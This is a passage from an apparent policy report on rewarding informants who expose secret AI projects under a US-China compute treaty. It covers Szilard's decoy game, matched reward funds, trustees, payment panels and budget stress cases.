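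The Soviet leadership at least said it was open to the idea. In September 1960 a scientist publicly asked Nikita Khrushchev whether he would let whole populations report violations to an international agency. Khrushchev replied that he was ready to sign such a proposal at any time, according to a newspaper report that Portnoy quotes. After meeting Khrushchev that October and having further talks in Moscow, Szilard believed that the Soviet government would seriously consider creating the conditions for such reports. He was less sure that it could get its citizens to trust those conditions.

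### A game with hidden bombs

To deal with these difficulties, Szilard proposed that the American government hide some bombs and rockets and reward citizens who found them. The government would give each weapon to a committee of three to seven people, who could lie, cheat and threaten to keep it hidden. They would receive a yearly bonus equal to their salaries for as long as it stayed hidden.

Each committee would write down where and how it had hidden its weapon. The government would seal the description in a numbered envelope and deposit it with the Control Commission, along with similar envelopes of blank paper. When a citizen reported a weapon, the government would have to name the matching envelope, and if there were none, the weapon would be a real violation.

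Other nations could open a random sample of envelopes, perhaps 50, to estimate how many weapons were still hidden. Suppose the government deposited 200 envelopes and citizens had found 60 weapons. If 15 of 50 envelopes drawn from the remaining 140 contained descriptions of weapons, about 42 weapons would still be hidden. Citizens would have found roughly 59% of the total, give or take eight percentage points. Because some envelopes would be blank, nobody could learn the number of hidden weapons by counting envelopes.

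Szilard argued that a bomb hidden in earnest would be as likely to be found as one hidden for the game, because the committees would already be doing their best. If weapons in the game rarely stayed hidden for more than a year or two, other nations would have little to fear. Citizens would also have something to find, and a Soviet version would not depend on them believing that an agency had defied its orders.

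The argument is weakest where it treats hiding a decoy as equivalent to hiding a real violation. A government could choose more loyal people for a real violation and punish informants far more harshly than it would in a game. But a large training project needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might talk, while a weapon in storage needs few people. The decoys could therefore make a real AI project look easier or harder to find than it was.

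### What an AI version would hide

Small clusters are the obvious choice for decoys. At the price Scher and colleagues give, 20 clusters of 16 H100s each would cost about $10 million. Each cluster would draw around 16 kilowatts, far below the 10 megawatts that satellites reliably detect, so the game would test whether people could find clusters that satellites miss. The treaty body should require decoys to use disabled chips, with heaters that draw as much power as working chips would. Otherwise a government could call a working cluster a decoy and use it until someone found it.

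A secret training run is harder to imitate, but the government could ask a few engineers at a declared site to train a harmless model and falsify the log, then see whether a colleague reported it. Banned research is the least suitable for a decoy, because a team that imitated it convincingly might actually do it.

The agreement would also need to exempt the game, because Article V of the draft bans undeclared clusters and Article X bans deliberate concealment that impedes monitoring from outside.

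Speed is a bigger difficulty. Inspectors who recover a hidden bomb after 18 months have removed the danger, but an AI project that stays hidden that long may have finished a model and copied it elsewhere. A result that reassured Szilard would therefore not be good enough for AI, where the decoys would have to turn up within weeks or a few months.

The game does make it easier for informants to come forward. A technician who thinks a cluster may be a decoy can report it without feeling disloyal, and if no envelope matches, she has exposed a real breach. The government could pay perhaps $100,000 for a decoy and the full scheduled reward for a violation, using the envelopes to tell them apart.

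Whether a cheating government would honour the larger reward depends on who ordered the breach. If a company or a disobedient agency hid the chips, the government would have good reason to pay, to show that it was keeping the treaty. If its leaders ordered the project, they would be more likely to arrest the informant than to reward her. Paying promptly for decoys would prove little, because exposing a decoy doesn't embarrass anyone in power. The offer would be credible only if the government had already deposited the money abroad and let someone else decide when to release it.

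### Getting the money to the informant

Portnoy doubted that any reward could reach an informant whose government opposed it. He found it hard to imagine how anyone would deliver the money or protect her right to travel. Making it a crime not to report would not help much either, because people who face contradictory orders from their government tend to do nothing. He put more faith in persuading citizens that the agreement served their country and themselves.

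As evidence of goodwill, he cited a 1958 survey in the United States, Britain, West Germany, France, Japan and India. Large majorities said they would personally report forbidden weapons, and scientists and engineers were more willing than other people. But the question was about "someone" secretly making weapons, and Portnoy noted that many respondents may not have pictured their own government.

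Jensen is more favourable to money, citing a comparison of American whistleblower laws in which laws that combined incentives with protection did far better than those that offered only protection. But Jensen still considers personal protection the most important incentive. The main example is an informant known as Jean-Pierre, who told the UN commander in Rwanda in January 1994 that militias were arming themselves and listing Tutsis to kill. He asked for passports for himself and his family and to have his Rwandan francs changed into dollars. UN headquarters refused the travel documents because it could not take part in "covert" activities. He had disappeared by the end of the month, and the genocide began in April.

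Jean-Pierre needed to leave the country more than he needed a large reward. A rival state can often get an informant out faster than an international organisation can, because it issues its own passports and has its own intelligence officers. An AI treaty body that lacked these would need member states to promise visas and transport before it received its first report.

### Matched payments by both rivals

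If the United States and China each put $50 million into one account in a third country, they could share the cost of every reward equally, no matter which of them the informant accused. A $20 million reward would cost each government $10 million. The treaty body's technical staff would confirm the facts, and neither government would vote on the payment.

An engineer who accepted this reward would be taking money her own government had set aside for it, so a charge of working for a foreign power would be harder to sustain. Neither state could restrict its half of the money to reports about the other. If the states could only raise the reward together, they also could not start a bidding war for each other's staff.

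Matching doesn't remove the reason to lie. If American intelligence planted a false accuser who deceived the staff, China would pay half of her reward, whereas if the United States funded the whole reward, it would only be paying its own agent. For either government, such sums are small compared with the political value of a successful accusation, so the main safeguard would have to be the quality of the checks.

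An accused state might also refuse to replace its $10 million after a payment, and its rival might then do the same. The account would still hold $80 million, enough for four more rewards. At the assumed rate of one reward every two years, the account would have an 89% chance of lasting another five years.

The two countries might not face equal risks of exposure. American engineers can travel and hire lawyers more freely, which could produce more reports about American projects. The United States would then be helping to fund rewards mainly for reports about itself. However, $20 million would be worth more to most Chinese engineers. Portnoy also cites writers who expected an autocratic system to produce more informants than a Western one, though neither this prediction nor the opposite one has been tested.

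### Which payer works best

The table compares the four possible payers. The ratings are judgements, since no arms agreement has paid rewards in any of these ways.

| Who pays | Credibility to informants | Risk of false reports | Acceptability to governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accused state | Good if a firm or disobedient agency is at fault, very poor if leaders ordered the breach | Low, but the state may also reject true reports | High, because no foreign money is involved |
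| A rival state | Good for speed, but the informant has no remedy if the rival doesn't pay | High, because the rival may want to believe the report or use it | Low, because it looks like espionage |
| All members jointly | Fair with a full reserve, poor if it depends on yearly dues | Moderate, if independent staff check the facts | Fairly high, though large payers may withhold money |
| Both rivals, in equal shares | Good once both have deposited the money | Moderate, for the same reason | Moderate, because each accepts the same exposure as the other |

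For an agreement led by the United States and China, matched payments look best. They provide money for reports about either government, and neither has to trust the other to pay. Joint funding by all members would spread the cost more widely but take longer to negotiate. Szilard's plan would suit breaches by firms, where the government has no secret of its own to protect. It could run alongside a matched fund, with each country's leader publicly asking citizens to report.

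Some informants would still go to a rival first, because the rival could get them out of the country. The matched fund could give both the informant and the rival a reason to share the report. If Washington had already paid an engineer $5 million, the fund could pay her the other $15 million, provided her evidence reached the treaty body within, say, 72 hours of her arrival.

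## Setting up the fund and testing it on five cases

To set up a matched fund, the United States and China would have to agree on what form the money takes, who holds it, when they top it up and who can release it. Each of these choices has come up in other international funds, although none of those funds pays informants.

### Cash, notes, pledges and insurance

Cash paid in at the start is the safest form of capital, but legislatures have to provide the whole sum at once for a fund that may not spend it for years.

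A state can postpone payment by giving the fund's trustee a promissory note, which is a written promise to pay that the trustee cashes when the fund needs money. The Green Climate Fund (GCF) finances climate projects in developing countries, and its board can commit notes as well as cash to them. At the end of March 2026 the GCF had $12.1 billion in cash and $5.3 billion in notes, according to its *Status of the GCF resources, portfolio and pipeline* (2026). Some notes stay uncashed for many years. In September 2025 the trustee still held about $639 million in British notes from the first funding round, which began in 2014, according to the World Bank's *Green Climate Fund Trust Fund Financial Report* (2025). A government has not defaulted just because its note is uncashed, but it could still refuse to pay when the trustee tries to cash it.

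A state pays nothing on a callable pledge until the fund asks for the money. The largest example is the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), the World Bank's original lending arm. In mid-2023 its member states had paid in $22 billion and promised another $296 billion on call, or 93% of its capital, according to the World Bank's *IBRD Callable Capital* (2024). The IBRD must use its available reserves before its directors can call the capital. They decide by a majority of votes, so no single member has a veto. Governments whose parliaments have already approved the money could pay within a few days or weeks, while others would need a few months to a year.

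Nobody has tested this promise. Member states have committed $796 billion in callable capital to the development banks, and in 80 years no bank has called any of it, according to a statement published by Japan's Ministry of Finance (2024). The IBRD's analysts had to imagine its three largest borrowers defaulting at once to find a scenario that might force a call.

A reward fund would need its pledges much more often than the IBRD has. If half of a $100 million reserve were cash, the fund could pay two rewards of $20 million before it needed the pledges. Assuming one reward every two years, as before, there is a 46% chance that three or more would fall due within five years. With $60 million in cash, the chance of needing the pledges drops to 24%. The founders should therefore pay in a far larger share than the IBRD's members did, and their legislatures should approve the pledges when they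 ratify the agreement.

Insurance could cover a run of large rewards. The World Bank used it for the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which was meant to get money to poor countries before an outbreak spread. Reinsurers and investors in catastrophe bonds carried the risk, and a smaller cash window paid for cases that the insurance didn't cover. In April 2020 the insurance window released $195.84 million for COVID-19. Meenan's *The future of pandemic financing* points out that the facility had by then paid out more than governments had put into it.

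A reward fund could buy an insurance policy that paid $20 million for every reward after the second in a year. At the assumed rate of rewards, the insurer would expect to pay about $330,000 a year. It would charge more, perhaps much more, because it would have no data on how often people report breaches. It would also want to see the evidence before paying, which would let more people learn who the informant was. The fund should therefore pay informants from its own cash and use the insurance money to refill the reserve.

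### What happened to signed pledges at the Green Climate Fund

A government can cut a pledge even after signing it. On 12 May 2026 Britain told the GCF that it would cut its contribution for 2024 to 2027 from £1.62 billion to £815 million, although it had signed an agreement to pay the full amount. The GCF Observer Network, a network of civil society groups that follow the board, called the cut unprecedented and said that no GCF policy provides for it (*Intervention on Status of GCF Resources, Portfolio, and Pipeline*, 2026). The United States had already withdrawn all its outstanding pledges when it announced that it would leave the Paris climate agreement again, according to Climate Funds Update (2026), which tracks climate finance.

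The Green Climate Fund's *Status of Pledges and Contributions (Initial Resource Mobilization)* (2026) reports that by 31 July 2026 states had confirmed $10.0 billion for the fund's current funding round and handed over $5.5 billion of it in cash or promissory notes. Some of the rest was not yet due. Still, a reward fund that had received the same share, 55%, of a $100 million reserve could pay two informants instead of five.

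### A trustee that neither rival controls

The GCF's board decides which projects to support, but the World Bank holds the money as trustee. In September 2025 it held $11.7 billion for the GCF in cash and investments and $4.7 billion in notes. The GCF confirms each funding decision to the trustee in writing. A reward fund could divide the work the same way. One body would decide whether an informant had earned a reward, and the trustee would have to pay once it received that decision.

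The World Bank itself would be a poor trustee for this fund. Its headquarters are in Washington and the United States is its largest shareholder, so China would doubt that it could pay someone who had exposed an American laboratory. The United States would likewise doubt that a bank in Beijing could pay someone who had exposed a Chinese laboratory.

A neutral country is a safer place to keep the fund's money, but not a completely safe one. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, and Switzerland, though neutral, joined the sanctions. The currency matters too, because most large dollar payments pass through American banks. The fund could divide its cash between two custodians, perhaps one in Switzerland and one in Singapore, and keep it mainly in currencies other than the dollar and the yuan. Both host countries would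 have to promise by treaty not to freeze the accounts or let a court seize them. With $60 million in cash, the fund could still pay one standard reward if either account were frozen.

Holding other currencies is also risky, because they can fall against the dollar. In the GCF's first funding round, Japan promised 154 billion yen, which was worth $1.5 billion at the time but only $978 million at the July 2026 exchange rate. The same percentage fall in one of the reward fund's two accounts would reduce $30 million to $19.6 million, slightly less than one reward. The fund should therefore set its target balance in dollars, even if it holds other currencies, and require members to cover any large loss.

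### Refilling the fund when the balance falls

The GCF raises money in rounds that each cover several years. In 2026, when many governments were cutting aid, it began preparing for its next round, which covers 2028 to 2031. A GCF board paper quoted by Third World Network, an organisation that follows negotiations on behalf of developing countries, describes conditions as "markedly more constrained and volatile" than in earlier rounds. A reward fund that depended on such rounds might run out of money and wait years for more.

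A safer rule would require the trustee to call on the pledges, without asking the Council, if cash fell below $40 million. The IBRD has had a similar rule since 1947, when its directors decided that the bank must call its capital if it needs the money to meet its obligations. Members that paid would then have, say, two years to renew their pledges.

The trigger should depend on free cash, meaning what remains after the trustee has set aside money for reports under investigation. Free cash can be much less than total holdings. In March 2026 the GCF had $17.3 billion in cash and notes, but only $1.4 billion was available for new decisions because the rest was committed to projects and other costs.

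The calls must not alert an accused government either. With $60 million in cash and a trigger of $40 million, a single reward would not lead to a call. The trustee could also send notices on the same two dates every year, even when it needs no money. It should report the balance to the two governments only after a delay, because a sudden drop of $20 million would be as revealing as a call.

### What private donors could pay for

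Private donors could give money before the treaty is in force. Some international funds can already accept private money, including, according to the American environmental group NRDC, the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage, which helps developing countries after climate disasters.

Donors' money would be most useful for work that has to start early. Beri and Baker note that other whistleblower programmes began slowly, possibly because few people knew about them, and recommend training, public endorsements and advice for people who are unsure whether to report. A gift of $5 million could pay for lawyers, secure reporting channels and publicity in several languages. A donor could also deposit $20 million for the first reward, so that an informant would not have to wait for two legislatures to act.

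The main doubt is whether the fund would be independent of its donor. Many people rich enough to give $20 million own shares in AI companies, and could benefit if a reward damaged a competitor. Others support campaigns to stop advanced AI, which would make an accused firm question the fund's motives. China might also suspect that an American billionaire's gift was really US government money, and the United States could suspect the same of a Chinese donor.

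Strict terms would reduce these doubts. Donors should give before anyone has made a report, disclose their holdings in AI companies, and have no say over cases or staff. The proposed ban on earmarking governments' gifts should also cover theirs. Once the governments had paid their share, the fund could stop using private money for rewards and spend it only on advice and publicity, which would end the donors' influence before the most sensitive cases began.

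### Binding the promise before the informant speaks

An informant gives up her only bargaining power when she hands over her information. The members want to pay her while they still need it, but once they have it, they can save $20 million by finding fault with her claim.

The members might still pay, because refusing could discourage future informants. Suppose they expect the next report to be worth $100 million to them and have a 50% chance of receiving it. If refusing to pay one informant lowered that chance to 40%, they would lose $10 million on average, half of the $20 million they saved by refusing. If the refusal became public and the chance fell to 20%, they would lose $30 million, so paying would be cheaper. But a reward fund has to keep most claims confidential to protect informants, so it could often hide a refusal.

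The promise therefore has to bind the fund before she speaks. The trustee should already hold the money, and the published terms should say that the fund "shall" pay, not "may" pay. The terms in force on the day she reports should apply to her claim even if the members change them later. As soon as staff find her report credible, the trustee should set aside the full $20 million so that nobody can spend it on something else.

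She also needs a way to enforce the promise. National courts generally can't hear claims against an international organisation, so she probably couldn't sue the fund. The treaty should give her a right to binding arbitration, through a lawyer if she wants to stay anonymous, and require the trustee to pay whatever the arbitrators award.

### How an accused state could block payment

None of this helps if payment depends on a formal finding of breach. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, if the United States were accused, it could refuse the inspection, reject the inspectors or, it appears, block the finding.

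Letting the Coalition Technical Body decide would not solve the problem, because either Council member can veto its decisions. The head of the Technical Body also needs both members' support to win a second four-year term. Excluding the accused from the vote would leave the decision to the only other member, so China alone would decide whether the United States had cheated.

Other parts of the draft allow action before the Council reviews it. Under Article XII, a state with "credible evidence" of a dangerous project may take Protective Actions, which the Council reviews afterwards. In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body can also tighten the limits on computing power for 30 days before the Council has to approve the change. If rewards required a formal finding, paying an engineer $20 million would take more agreement than sabotaging the data centre she had reported.

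Rewards could follow the same order. The fund would pay once independent people had confirmed the facts, and the Council could review the case later. The Council might then change the rules for future claims, but it could not take back the money unless the informant had committed fraud.

### Who should release the money

The founders could tie payment to a formal finding, to confirmation by inspectors or to the decision of a separate panel.

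| What releases the reward | Who could block it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| A formal finding by the Council | Either member | Honest informants go unpaid |
| Confirmation by the treaty body's inspectors | The accused state, by refusing access, or either member, by veto | Inspectors fear for their budget or jobs |
| A decision by a separate panel | No single government | Someone deceives or puts pressure on the panel |

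A separate panel looks best for deciding payments. It could have five members: one chosen by the United States, one chosen by China, and three from other countries whom both governments had accepted before any case began. The panel would decide by majority, so neither government's member could block a payment alone. Members would serve a single term, so they would not need to please anyone to be reappointed.

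The pandemic facility shows the value and the danger of leaving this decision to outsiders. A calculation agent independent of the World Bank decided whether an outbreak met the conditions for an insurance payment, according to the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*. This made it harder for anyone who stood to lose money to dispute the result. But the payment had seven conditions, and the agent did not find that COVID-19 had met them until 16 April 2020, five weeks after the World Health Organization described the outbreak as a pandemic. The last of the money did not reach the recipient countries until September, according to the World Bank (2020).

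A reward panel should have fewer conditions. It would need to decide whether there was a breach, whether the informant's evidence was new and useful, and whether she had helped to plan or stage the breach. It could do this even without access to the secret site. Baker and colleagues suggest asking employees for details that should match a state's declarations, such as how much computing power their project uses. A mismatch could confirm part of a report. They also note that nuclear non-proliferation inspectors can presume that a state has something to hide if it refuses to cooperate. The panel could count a refused inspection as evidence, but not as proof, because a state might refuse in order to protect military secrets.

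Paying in stages would help the informant while the panel worked. The fund could pay $1 million in monthly instalments once staff found her report credible, $9 million when inspectors confirmed the facts, and $10 million when the panel had ruled out a staged breach. If the accused state refused an inspection, the panel could release the other $19 million itself. The Council's formal finding would affect sanctions but not her reward.

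Staged payment also makes the offer slightly more attractive. Suppose half of informants pass the first check and a quarter eventually receive the full reward. An informant could then expect $5.25 million on average, compared with $5 million if she had to wait for the final decision. For every confirmed report, the fund would spend $1 million on one that passed the first check but later failed. Some of that money would go to liars, so staff should stop the monthly payments as soon as a report fails.

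The U.S. Senate's chip bill has two rules that would suit this system. Claimants must submit their information under penalty of perjury, and the agency must update them on their case at least every 90 days. Regular updates would make it harder for a fund to delay a claim until the claimant gave up.

### An illustrative budget

The budget below combines these choices. All the figures are illustrations, and no government has agreed to any of them.

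| Part of the fund | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cash reserve | $60 million | $30 million each from the United States and China, paid before the agreement takes effect |
| Callable pledges | $40 million | $20 million from each, already approved by its legislature |
| Running costs | $5 million a year | A levy of 50 cents per H100 equivalent on an assumed 10 million chips |
| Refilling from fines | 40% of each collected fine | Any member state that fines a firm |

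The standard reward is $20 million. Someone who reports a firm instead receives 30% of the collected fine if that is more than $20 million, up to $30 million. The trustee calls on the pledges when free cash falls below $40 million.

The fund takes a larger share of the fine than the informant does, so that successful cases can help pay for those without a fine. It breaks even when a member collects a fine of $50 million, because its 40% share covers the standard reward. From a fine of $100 million, the fund receives $40 million and pays a reward of $30 million, leaving $10 million for the reserve. Refilling is slow, since replacing the $60 million in cash would take six such fines.

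### The five cases

Each case starts with a full fund. The balances leave out interest and the monthly payments to informants whose reports fail.

| Case | Who pays | Cash left | Pledges left | What fails first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperative state fines a private firm $100 million | The firm | $70 million | $40 million | The transfer of the fund's share |
| A government laboratory breaks the agreement | The United States and China, $10 million each | $40 million | $40 million | Confirmation of the facts |
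| A firm in a non-member state hides a large cluster | The United States and China, $10 million each | $40 million | $40 million | Protection against a staged breach |
| Three informants earn $20 million each in one year | The United States and China, $30 million each | Nothing until the pledges arrive, then $40 million | Nothing | The speed of the call |
| The largest contributor withholds its money | Nobody, as there is no reward to pay | $60 million | $20 million that the fund can rely on | Running costs |

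**A private firm in a cooperative state.** The fund pays the informant $20 million once the panel approves the claim, leaving it with $40 million in cash. When the state collects the fine, it sends the fund $40 million, and the informant gets another $10 million. The weak point is the wait for the state's transfer. If the finance ministry holds it back for two years, the fund has to operate without that money. If the state settles for a fine of $25 million, the fund receives only $10 million and ends with $50 million in cash.

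**A government laboratory.** The government that broke the agreement provides half of the reward, but it paid that money into the fund before anyone accused it. Its best chance of stopping the payment is to keep inspectors out and argue that nobody has proved the breach. It could also later refuse to honour its pledge. The fund would then have $40 million in cash and $20 million in reliable pledges, enough for three more rewards. On the earlier assumptions, the fund would have a 76% chance of lasting five years without new money.

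**A firm in a non-member state.** Members have no right to inspect the site, and the draft by Scher and colleagues encourages but doesn't oblige them to help detect such projects. The panel would have to rely on satellite images, suppliers' records and the informant's own documents. Nobody fines the firm or takes its chips, so its owner could stage a breach with a friend to collect the reward and lose very little. The panel should hold back the last $10 million until it can trace who paid for the hardware.

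**Three rewards in one year.** If rewards arrive independently, the chance of three or more in a year is about 1.4%, but linked reports could make it much higher. All three informants receive their money from the cash reserve. The second reward brings the balance down to $20 million and triggers a call for all $40 million in pledges. If both legislatures have approved the money in advance, it could arrive within weeks. Otherwise the fund could be empty for up to a year, and a fourth informant would have to wait.

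**The largest contributor withholds.** Suppose the United States refuses to honour its pledge and forbids American firms to pay the levy. It can't take back the $30 million in cash it has already paid. If American firms own half of the declared chips, the fund's office loses $2.5 million a year, half of its budget. The office might have to dismiss staff while the reward account still held $60 million. At 4% interest, that money would earn $2.4 million a year, so the rules should let the office use the interest in such an emergency.

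The result would be far worse if the United States withheld its money from the start. The fund would have only China's $30 million, and China would be unlikely to leave it there to reward reports about itself. The trustee should therefore hold the first deposit separately and return it if the other government has not paid within, say, 90 days. Neither government's obligations under the agreement should begin until both deposits have arrived.

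If more countries joined, one refusal would do less damage, because on the UN scale the United States would owe only $8.8 million of the $40 million in pledges.

### Warning signs

An independent auditor should watch for signs that the fund might fail to pay. The auditor would need to see the register of claims, though not the informants' names. The limits in the table are suggestions.

| Warning sign | Why it matters | When to act |
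|---|---|---|
| A member has not paid after a call | The next informant may have to wait | After 30 days |
| A member reduces a signed pledge | Other members may copy it | Immediately |
| Free cash is below the trigger and the trustee has made no call | Someone may be protecting a member from a bill | Immediately |
| The panel has approved a claim but the informant has no money | Future informants will doubt the promise | After 30 days |
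| Reports are waiting for a first check | The office may lack staff or be dealing with a flood of false tips | After 60 days |
| The panel rejects nearly every claim against one country | That country may be putting pressure on the panel or blocking inspections | After several rejections |

The auditor should compare money received with money promised, because pledge totals can look healthy for a long time even when the money hasn't arrived. The loss and damage fund had received only $446 million of the $817 million pledged, according to Climate Funds Update (2026). Published totals can also be out of date. GCF Watch's *Daily Updates* (2026) reports that the Green Climate Fund's secretariat told its board on 30 June 2026 that Britain's cut had reduced pledges for the current round from $10.6 billion to $9.6 billion. A month later, the fund's public list still included the full British pledge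 because Britain and the fund had not yet amended their signed agreement.

Unpaid informants would be harder to notice than unpaid pledges, because a government's missed payment appears in the accounts, while an informant in hiding may be unable to complain in public. Informants should be able to contact the auditor directly. The auditor should also publish how many claims were approved and how many were paid each year, late enough that the figures don't reveal a case still under investigation.
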